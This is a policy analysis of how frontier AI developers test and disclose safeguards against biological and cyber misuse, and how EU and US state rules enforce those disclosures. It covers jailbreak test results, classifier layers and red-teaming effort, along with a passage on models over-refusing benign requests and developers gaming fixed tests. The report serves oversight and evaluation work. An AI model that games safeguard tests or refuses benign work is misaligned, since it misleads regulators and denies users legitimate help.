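The drafters of the EU code considered numerical indicators but rejected many. The reason they give most often in the change notes to the third draft is that key performance indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", which means that a company can meet the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. One deleted indicator counted the engineering hours a developer spent bringing out a model's capabilities. The drafters thought that it didn't suit the size and structure of many companies, and that the hours wouldn't have been sufficient evidence.

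The same problem would affect a fixed test of safeguards. If regulators published 200 jailbreak prompts and required that fewer than 1 percent of them succeed, developers could train their classifiers on those prompts. Every company might then pass, and users could still get harmful help by using jailbreak prompts outside the set.

Secret tests would reduce this problem. The third draft suggests that independent third parties hold test sets for the highest levels of risk. An outside evaluator normally has to send its prompts through the developer's system, which lets the developer record them. However, Appendix 3.5 of the final code forbids signatories from storing or analysing this material without the evaluator's express permission. Gaming is therefore a good argument against a public pass mark, but a weaker one against a common test that developers don't see in advance.

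The drafters also thought the science was immature. The third draft describes the state of the art in assessing systemic risk as "under-developed", and the final code's recitals call the search for effective methods an evolving challenge. A premature standard could do some harm. If it were built around single-message jailbreaks, for example, developers might focus on blocking those and neglect attacks spread over a long conversation.

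Regulators could revise a common test as technology and risks develop, though. According to the third draft, the AI Office may encourage updates to the code for the same reason. Revisions would be slow and would make results harder to compare from year to year, but each version would still give readers a consistent measure, which they don't have now.

A more difficult objection to a common measure is that products differ. The success rate of attacks through a chat window is useful evidence about safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is very little evidence about a model with downloadable weights, because attackers can remove the classifier and train away the refusals. For such a model, the relevant figure might be how much time and money it takes to undo the safeguards. A single measure for both would mislead people, so a regulator would need at least two,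 along with separate versions for biology and cyberattacks.

A fixed test could also waste effort on models that wouldn't be dangerous even without safeguards. The third draft points out that if a simple but rigorous test conclusively rules out some level of risk, more sophisticated testing is unnecessary.

Finally, the drafters wanted to leave room for better methods. Under the final code's recitals, developers deserve recognition for advancing the state of the art if they achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently by other means. This is sensible, but it strengthens the case for a common measure, because nobody can show that a new safeguard is equal or superior to an old one without a shared way of measuring both.

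### The case for fixing more

The main argument for prescribed measures is that developers who choose their own test, attacker and unit of measurement can choose the combination that makes their safeguards look strongest. They can do this without being dishonest, because a team that believes in its classifier may sincerely think that a script of known jailbreaks is the sensible way to test it.

Stanford Law School objects that SB 53 leaves the test open, while Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law sets no minimum. These are separate objections, because a law could specify the test without setting a minimum. Nutrition labels, for example, list a food's sugar content, but buyers decide how much is too much.

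The drafters' approach to theft suggests that a fixed standard can still leave developers flexibility. When companies complained that an earlier draft was too prescriptive about security measures, the drafters kept the standard but adopted what the third draft calls an "outcome-based approach", which set the security level that companies had to reach and let them choose the tools. A similar approach could work for misuse. The rules would define an attacker and a common unit, and each developer would decide how to combine classifiers, refusal training and account bans.

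Even the security rules, the more precise half of the code, wouldn't let a reader rank two developers. They define the attacker but don't produce a score, and they don't require companies to publish how many months their defences would last against ten professionals.

Many objections to fixed measures are objections to pass marks and apply much less to common reporting items. Every developer could report the same short list of items: the number of attacks tried or hours spent, the testers' skills and access, what counted as a success, the number of successes, and the result with the safeguards switched off. A developer that had tested very little would report small numbers. Companies could still game some of these items, for example by having testers put in many hours with little effort, but the list wouldn't stop anyone from using a better method.

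Signatories already have to give the AI Office most of this information in the Model Report, in any layout they choose. The list would make the biggest difference to public documents. Readers would see that A's zero jailbreaks came from a scripted test and B's single jailbreak came from 500 hours of expert work, and they would probably stop assuming that A was safer. To find out which developer had the stronger safeguards, they would also need both companies to take the same test in addition to their own.

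## What have developers disclosed about their safeguards so far?

Developers published many figures on their safeguards in 2026, but even the figures for a single model can be hard to reconcile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, gives several results for how reliably Astra refuses harmful biological requests, ranging from 82.9 to 99.8 percent. All of them may be accurate, because they come from different tests, but a reader who saw only one could conclude that the safeguards were either nearly perfect or fairly unreliable.

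Astra's capabilities also make strong safeguards important. OpenAI treats them as "High" in biology and chemistry, which means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Astra is also the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

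### Biological misuse: GPT-6 Astra

The table compares Astra's results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Test | Tester | Protections in place | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological requests | OpenAI | Refusal training only | 0.998 safe | 0.943 safe |
| Dual-use biological requests | OpenAI | Refusal training only | 0.970 safe | 0.911 safe |
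| Benign biological requests | OpenAI | Refusal training only | 0.978 not refused | 0.989 not refused |
| Jailbreaks, high-risk biology | OpenAI | Refusal training only | 97.3% refused (95.6 to 98.7) | 5.8% refused (3.6 to 8.1) |
| Jailbreaks, severe biology | OpenAI | Refusal training only | 98.2% refused (96.8 to 99.5) | 10.3% refused (7.4 to 13.5) |
| BioTIER, requests the model should refuse | SecureBio | Safeguarded version | 82.9% refused | 66.2% refused |
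| BioTIER, benign requests | SecureBio | Safeguarded version | 95.3% allowed | 99% allowed |

For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past its earlier models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra can't have passed simply by learning one attacker's style. The confidence intervals are about as wide as 350 to 400 prompts per category would produce, which is enough to rule out luck as an explanation for the difference between the two models.

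The difference still exaggerates how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI notes that Sol's low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. If a test includes only attacks that worked on one model, that model will fail nearly every time, and a different model would probably do better even if its safeguards were no stronger. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same amount of time to work on each model.

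OpenAI also ran a test that is closer to this, in which attackers held longer conversations with the model and adjusted their approach based on its answers. If an attacker had ten attempts, for example, the model passed only if it avoided giving harmful help in all ten. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models and plots the results against the number of attempts.

OpenAI ran all of its own tests in the table on the model without its classifiers. The results therefore measure one layer of protection, and an attacker using the public product would also have to get past the others.

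SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version with safeguards in place and found a lower refusal rate, even though its test, BioTIER, only checks whether the model refuses requests and doesn't involve skilled attackers. The model gave substantive answers to about 17% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This is most likely because SecureBio and OpenAI differ on what the model should refuse. OpenAI deliberately allows some dual-use questions, and SecureBio may have included such questions in its test.

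SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary a lot in risk. So the 17 might mostly involve borderline questions about laboratory technique, or they might include a few serious failures. The percentages alone don't show which, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of BioTIER requests alongside them.

Astra also refuses harmless questions more often. In SecureBio's test, it refused 4.7 percent of benign requests, up from 1 percent, and in OpenAI's own biological test the rate rose from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. The card's overview presents Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That may be true across all subjects, but in biology part of the safety gain seems to have come from refusing more in general.

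#### How refusals affect the capability scores

Refusals make it harder to measure a model's danger as well as its safety. Astra scored 63.33 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. But Astra refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90 percent.

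The adjusted score suggests that the model may have this knowledge but withhold it. A reader who saw only the raw score might think that the model lacked the knowledge and hardly needed a classifier. OpenAI avoids this problem in some of its more demanding biological tests by also testing a helpful-only version of Astra.

OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and used them to test its biological safeguards. It shared the scenarios with selected outside experts but hasn't published them because they might help an attacker. The public account of the safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's leadership used when it decided that the protections were sufficient for release.

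### Cyber misuse: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and can switch on a stricter setting for accounts that look risky. Activation classifiers, a kind of probe, pause an answer that may be turning harmful while a separate check examines it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biological and cyber topics and sends relevant ones to a second model, which can block the response. OpenAI can then restrict or ban accounts that keep causing concern. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company added the activation classifiers for GPT-5.6, then invested more in the model's own refusals for Astra.

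On the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra's refusal training alone stopped 91.5 percent of attacks (88.4 to 94.4), compared with 59 percent for Sol. Astra did clearly worse on this set than in biology, although the two sets of prompts may not be equally difficult.

OpenAI then used ExploitBench to test the model together with its other safeguards. The benchmark contains 41 known vulnerabilities in a widely used JavaScript engine, and a model has to turn each one into a working attack. Astra got full marks in the capability tests. When testers tried previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks on the safeguarded model, none produced a qualifying exploit on the same benchmark. Since Astra had already shown it could write these exploits, the failures are fairly convincing evidence that the safeguards work against known methods.

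OpenAI's testers also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help develop exploits. The company says it has added mitigations, but it doesn't report how many jailbreaks the testers found or how long each took to find.

OpenAI reports that one part of its automated testing used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years of continuous use of one chip. This counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking programs. The testers could also read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which real attackers can't. The company adds that its newer attack programs achieve more with the same computing, so the same number of hours in a future system card might represent a harder test.

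Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra, using an interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI judges a jailbreak's severity first by how much prohibited behaviour it unlocks and then by how much it degrades the model's abilities, so the testers may have found less severe jailbreaks that didn't count. OpenAI describes their access in some detail, but its account of their work doesn't include the organisations' names or the hours they spent.

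#### What vetted users can do

OpenAI gives some security professionals access to Daybreak Blue, a less restricted configuration, through a programme with identity checks. The company publishes completion rates for both this and the standard configuration, which show roughly how much the standard restrictions block.

| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
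| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. But for a large share of exploit work, vetting is the main barrier to an attacker. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it considers, and individual users must turn on extra account security. However, it describes the vetting but reports no test of how hard it would be to get through with a false identity or a stolen account. It also reports no test of its account bans.

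The disclosure covers only the existence of these two safeguards, but it gives a method, a result and an error range for refusal training. This is understandable because running 400 prompts is much easier than testing an identity check realistically. So the best-measured safeguard isn't necessarily the one that matters most against a determined attacker.

#### Cheaper and newer models

On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card. Sol refused 81.3 percent of the jailbreaks for severe biological requests and Luna refused 73 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for Astra. OpenAI gave both models the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts and refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for details. Readers therefore need both cards to assess how well GPT-6 Luna resists misuse.

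OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes the card at length, reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and considers the problem partly mitigated. OpenAI also planned to reduce cyber refusals at launch only for a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

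The regression shows that a result for one version may not hold for the next, even when the version number barely changes.

### Anthropic's safeguards before and after 2026

Anthropic is the better case for comparing disclosures over time because it published a substantial report on its safeguards before any of the three sets of rules applied. The 2025 report covered Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it set seven criteria for showing this.

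The report covered existence, method and result. It had sections on large-scale human red-teaming of earlier classifiers, automated tests and red-teaming of the classifiers before release, the bug bounty, how well the company responded to new jailbreaks, and whether the safeguards were sufficient overall. An appendix gave early results from a trial of how much the model could help people who used a recently discovered jailbreak. Such a trial measures danger more directly than a success rate does, because it tests what people can do with the answers.

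Anthropic organises its early 2026 risk report around the danger instead. The chapter on non-novel chemical and biological weapons covers the threat and the models' capabilities, then the mitigations, and ends with an overall assessment of the risk. The mitigations for ASL-3 models include classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to jailbreaks.

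This part of the chapter takes up about three pages, while the 2025 report was 25 pages long, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Page counts are a crude measure, and some of the missing detail may be in other documents, but three pages leave much less room to explain how a particular classifier was tested. An advantage of the newer format is its section on how the mitigations have changed since the previous risk report.

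Anthropic reports further tests in its system cards. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on single harmful requests, benign requests and longer conversations. Anthropic also tested malicious use of its coding tool and of the model's ability to control a computer. The company then publishes short summaries on its Transparency Hub website, where it says it used the same chemical and biological protections for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Claude Opus 5.

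The same type of classifier may not work equally well on two models. OpenAI, for instance, trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of internal activity differ. So although it makes sense to describe shared protections once, a reader who learns that Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections as Opus 5 would still need test results for Sonnet 5.5 to know whether they work as well on that model.

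Opus 5's safeguards against cyber misuse have a two-stage design similar to Astra's. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier. The classifiers let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, where it is more often used for attacks. Vetted users can apply for an exemption.

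*Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that the classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42 percent to 5 percent, with little change in measured resistance to attack. The drop attracted attention when Opus 5 came out, and it is good for customers because the safeguards interfere less often. But a lower trigger rate by itself could come from either a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one, so readers need the resistance figures alongside it.

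### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind divides its disclosures among three kinds of document. Its framework sets out the general procedure. According to its *Frontier Safety* page, separate safety reports contain the full evaluation results and mitigation plans, and model cards contain summaries.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is one of the fuller disclosures. It covers weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and discusses misalignment in a more exploratory way. Google published it in November 2025, after the AI Act's duties began to apply but before California's did.

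The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro discloses that the model reached the "alert threshold" for cyber capabilities under Google's framework, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. This shows that the model has become more capable and that its safeguards may matter more, but it does not measure how well those safeguards work.

xAI takes yet another approach. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has one section on malicious use and another on dual-use capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, with methods and results for each risk. The company describes only the capability assessment as carried out "in accordance with" its safety framework.

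That division could matter in California. If xAI's framework treats capability testing as the risk assessment, publishing the results on whether Grok refuses to help may be voluntary, and xAI might be free to drop them from a future card.

| Developer | Documents | What they contain on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One system card for several models | Refusal rates with error ranges, outside tests, testing effort, a summary of an internal safeguards report |
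| Anthropic | Risk reports, system cards and website summaries | Tests of harmful requests, descriptions of safeguards, an overall judgement of risk |
| Google DeepMind | Framework, safety reports and model cards | Evaluation results and mitigation plans, capability thresholds |
| xAI | Framework and system card | Separate results for malicious use and dangerous capabilities |

### Can one framework serve Europe and California?

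METR's template suggests that one document can cover both the EU code and California's SB 53. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU code, and METR revised it in November to cover SB 53 as well. The new version marks which passages come from the code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from elsewhere. It also adds a section on reporting risks from internal use, on which California requires regular summaries.

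The revision also removed the template's separate heading for "Mitigation effectiveness". The August version had one, but the November version lists only "Safety mitigations" and "Security mitigations" in that chapter. Companies may still discuss effectiveness under those headings, and neither regime requires a separate one, but having one would make an omission easier to spot.

Some developers' documents now use language from both the EU code and California's law. xAI calls its policy a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is nearly the term California's law uses. In its card for Grok 4.20, xAI also assesses the four risks named in the EU code's safety chapter, which the company signed.

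Google DeepMind's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is also structured like the EU code. It has headings for risk identification, inherent risk, mitigation, residual risk and "risk acceptance determination". The last is also a heading in METR's template, which follows the code. Comparing inherent with residual risk is similar to the code's comparison of a fully elicited model with a mitigated one. In principle, this structure should lead Google to explain how much its safeguards reduce risk.

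The dates make it less likely that SB 53 was the main influence. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed the law, and was still current when the law took effect in January 2026. It already defined dangerous capability levels for misuse. Version 3.1, which replaced it that April, added a category of "Tracked Capability Levels" beside them.

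A developer can more easily produce a single framework than a single report on each model, because the EU's Model Report must contain far more than a public system card. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report could presumably supply much of the material for a Model Report, with the system card as a public version based on the same tests.

### What companies already did in 2025

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025 just after the code, provides the best broad baseline. In it, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure under the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they searched frameworks and model cards for matching passages. They found relevant quotations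 from at least five companies for most measures.

This shows that the drafters mostly wrote down things that some companies already did or had promised to do, but not that most companies did them. The sample included more than a dozen companies, so five could be fewer than half, and a relevant quotation may be a general promise, not evidence of practice. Stelling and colleagues also stress that they weren't assessing legal compliance. Their study is therefore better evidence that the measures were feasible than that companies reported well on their safeguards.

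Reporting in 2025 was very uneven. Anthropic's system card for the two Claude 4 models ran to 122 pages, excluding the separate safeguards report. The Future of Life Institute counted 36 of those pages on frontier risks and two on external evaluations.

Other companies published far less. Fortune reported in 2025 that an AI governance expert had called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". A Google spokesperson said the company would release a more complete report once per model family. The expert worried that Google might then release specialised versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, without results of their own. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and drew similar criticism. OpenAI released no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

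### How independent reviewers judge the documents

Independent reviewers have mostly examined whether companies explain their tests, which is easier to check than whether the safeguards work. In its November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute listed the dangers each company's published evaluations covered, the methodological details the company gave and where to find them. One entry on cyber risk, for example, records eight challenges that test four skills, including reconnaissance and operational security, along with the tools available to the model and the baselines. These tests measure what a model can do, so a company could do well on this indicator and still publish very little about its classifiers.

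Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* uses a standard that is more relevant to safeguards. A reader should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the mitigations, and finally to the remaining risk. If any of these steps is missing, the document may still be candid and useful, but the reader has to take the company's conclusion partly on trust.

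The sample is eight documents: three OpenAI system cards, two from Anthropic, a model card and a framework report for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's *Safety & Preparedness Report* for Muse Spark, a model from April 2026. Seven of the eight date from before SB 53 took effect, and the oldest OpenAI card covers GPT-4, so the study is more useful for its standard than as evidence of what the new rules achieved.

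By that standard, Astra's card does fairly well on known cyber jailbreaks. Readers can see what the model achieves on ExploitBench, that known attacks on the safeguarded model achieved nothing comparable, and why OpenAI thinks the layers work together. The card is harder to follow on biology. OpenAI reports refusal rates and concludes that the safeguards are sufficient, but it hasn't published the internal report that links the two. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have concluded otherwise if SecureBio had found a refusal rate of 70 percent instead of 82.9.

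### Did the rules make reporting fuller?

Some companies have reported more about their safeguards since 2025, but the rules are probably not the main reason for the detailed figures. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code clearly requires developers to publish such figures, so the rules can't directly explain why OpenAI published confidence intervals or SecureBio's less favorable result. Anthropic published this kind of information in its 2025 report without a legal duty to do so.

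OpenAI's account may also be long because the company had to persuade customers and governments that releasing Astra was safe, which it would have had to do even without SB 53. Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's own framework required safeguards even for using it inside the company.

The rules may still have encouraged public disclosure indirectly. A signatory of the EU code has to collect its evaluation results for the AI Office, so publishing some of them takes little extra work. A company that has already given a regulator an unfavourable result also has less to gain from hiding it from the public. Both effects are hard for outsiders to observe because the Model Reports are confidential.

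The rules' influence is easier to see in the frameworks, where xAI uses a term from California's law and Google uses headings that resemble the EU code's. Much of this could be relabelling. A "residual risk" heading improves disclosure only if the text under it explains how much the safeguards reduced the risk and how the company knows.

The clearest benefit may be reports on models that would otherwise have had none. In 2025, OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute, so a developer can no longer leave out a model above the threshold just because a stronger one exists. OpenAI's publication of results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna is consistent with this, although it might well have published them anyway.

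xAI offers the most suggestive timing. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 18 days after the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply, and it mentions that the evaluated versions are available to customers in the EU. It describes safeguards that refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. The timing doesn't prove that the AI Act prompted the card, and xAI may have been planning one already. But if the rules did change anyone's behaviour, it was more likely a company in xAI's position than Anthropic, which was publishing detailed safeguard tests before it had to.

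## Who checks that the disclosures are accurate?

Most of the safeguard figures that developers publish come from their own tests, and readers usually can't confirm them. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical biological weapons classifier reports that an outside firm attacked it for 200 hours and got full answers to two of ten requests. The firm might have spent only 20 hours, or the developer might have left out a second test that went worse. The report might also be accurate but the ten requests easy to block, in which case the classifier could still be weak.

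A regulator with access to the company's records could discover the missing hours or the missing test. Someone has to attack the classifier independently to find out that the requests were too easy. An auditor, who compares what a company did with what it promised, might notice the false number of hours but normally wouldn't assess the quality of the requests.

### What the European Commission can do

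Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.

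With these powers, the Commission could check the claim about the classifier by asking for the firm's logs, comparing them with the Model Report, and then having its own experts try the ten requests along with some harder ones. The state laws don't expressly give any regulator a comparable power to test a model.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

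Providers risk a fine if they intentionally or negligently break the Act, refuse a request for information or access, or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The rule on misleading information most naturally applies to answers to formal requests, but a signatory sends its Model Report without a formal request. If the report contained a false number of hours, the Commission might therefore have to argue that the developer had breached its underlying duties under Article 55. It could avoid that argument by formally requesting the same information.

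The Commission made its first information requests in late August 2026. A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach, and the public may never see the answers because of the Act's confidentiality rules.

### What the state attorneys general can punish

In the states, the attorney general has to go to court to recover a penalty.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
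| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Powers or duties begin | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |

California and New York both penalise large frontier developers for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. In these states and Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the rules on safeguard disclosures. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that private citizens can't sue under the laws. It also says that the attorney general has exclusive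 enforcement power, but New York's new office and Illinois's emergency management agency can themselves impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its registration-style disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

These penalties are small for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The total could be higher if a court counted each false statement separately, but the laws don't specify how to count a claim that a company repeats in ten system cards. For most large developers, the embarrassment of losing would probably matter more than the money.

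The attorneys general also have to find out that something is wrong. They have general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas, but neither California's nor New York's act gives them routine access to a developer's test records.

#### False statements and good faith

Both states ban frontier developers from publishing or making claims that are false or misleading in a material way, if the claims concern their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have followed their framework. The text on Public.Law doesn't limit the ban to documents the law requires, so the ban should also cover what a developer says about the biological classifier in a blog post or interview.

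The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause in the New York State Senate text covers only large ones, so a smaller company could break the rule without facing that penalty. The ban may also not cover false claims about identity checks meant to stop human hackers, because the definition of catastrophic risk probably doesn't include cyberattacks directed by humans. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, might still apply, and New York's act expressly leaves other legal duties in place.

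Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that its classifier blocked 98 percent of attacks, then discovers that a bug in the grading software had hidden many successful ones. The developer believed its figure, so the exemption depends on whether it should have noticed the bug. Its defence would be good if it had spot-checked a sample of answers by hand, but much weaker if its own engineers had warned that the grader was unreliable.

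#### Do the penalties reward vague promises?

To some extent they do, because a developer can't easily break a promise to use "robust" safeguards. Several things limit how far a company can take this:

- A framework that hardly describes how the developer applies mitigations may not count as a compliant document at all, and failing to publish one is itself a violation. New York's requirement of detail makes this argument stronger there.
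- A vague statement can still mislead. If a company calls its classifier robust after its own testers defeated it in an afternoon, the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading.
- A developer that has already published a specific promise can't quietly replace it with a vague one, because it must publish material changes with a justification.
- Signatories of the EU code also have to explain their safeguards to the AI Office, where a vague answer can lead to more questions.

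None of these rules require a developer to promise a particular level of performance. A company that writes a moderately detailed framework without numbers is probably safe from penalties as long as it does what the framework describes.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even a fairly specific framework can leave room for disagreement about what the company promised. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required certain safeguards at that level and that the company hadn't put them in place. These safeguards were mainly meant to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, rather than to prevent misuse, but the duty to follow the framework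 is the same for both.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that had high cyber capability and could also work autonomously over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

To settle the disagreement, someone has to decide whether the framework included the autonomy condition, which is a legal question. If it did, someone also has to judge whether the model met the condition, which is a technical question that depends on tests OpenAI designed and ran.

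The good-faith exception protects only reasonable statements. It could cover OpenAI's public claim that it had followed its framework, but it doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply. If a court decided that the text required the safeguards, OpenAI could be liable for leaving them out even if it had sincerely read the text differently. A court might still consider an honest misreading when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

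An outside evaluator could help with the technical part by testing how long the model can work alone. The legal part would still need a court, or at least an auditor willing to say that the company had not followed its own text.

### What outside evaluators can find out

The EU code provides for outside testing both before and after release. Before release, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own teams. A signatory can skip this if its model is similarly safe to an existing one, or if the signatory can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

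If the search fails, the signatory has to treat the missing evaluation as a possible source of extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. For the invented classifier, that could mean a wider safety margin, which might turn a narrow pass into a fail. The signatory still decides how much uncertainty to add.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

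- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that model's chain of thought, if it has one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought where available

Access to both versions is especially useful for checking claims about safeguards. If the helpful-only version answers 45 of 50 harmful requests and the released version answers three of the same 50, the safeguards are blocking most of them. The comparison works best when the released version comes with the same classifiers that customers' requests go through, but the measure doesn't expressly require this.

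#### Protection from retaliation

Testing safeguards looks a lot like misuse. An evaluator who sends hundreds of requests about pathogens will probably trigger account monitoring and may also break the developer's terms of use. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice therefore bars signatories from retaliating legally or technically against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Technical retaliation would presumably include cutting off an evaluator's account after an unwelcome result.

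To qualify for the protection, evaluators must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission, deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety, or threaten anyone with their findings.

That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The exception is sensible, since nobody should publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons before the developer has fixed it, but it is most likely to delay the most serious findings. An evaluator could reduce that delay by publishing the result ("we got full answers to six of ten requests") and withholding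 the method.

Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they need permission to train their models on the tests. Without this rule, a developer could train its model to refuse the evaluator's exact requests, and the next round of tests would make the safeguards look better than they are.

Developers still have a lot of control. They publish the criteria for choosing evaluators and assess the applications, and the Code doesn't define what counts as an "adequate" number of evaluators or level of access. Models that qualify as "similarly safe" are also exempt from this access requirement. This can work well if a developer wants serious testing, but a reluctant developer could choose a few friendly evaluators and argue that they were enough.

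#### The states' much smaller duty

California and New York only require a large developer to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could satisfy this requirement by stating that none were involved, although that might conflict with its framework if it had committed to outside testing there. It could also report that two organisations tested the model without saying whether they attacked its safeguards or only measured its capabilities.

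Neither act gives evaluators a right of access or protects them from retaliation. If an independent researcher in California finds that a developer's published refusal rate is wrong, SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from closing the researcher's account.

### What Illinois requires auditors to examine

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act copies most of California's disclosure rules and also requires an annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies the audit as what sets the act apart from the laws in California and New York.

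Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as covering compliance with the act's obligations, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits them to section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, redactions, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

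The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
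- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

#### Does the audit test the safeguards?

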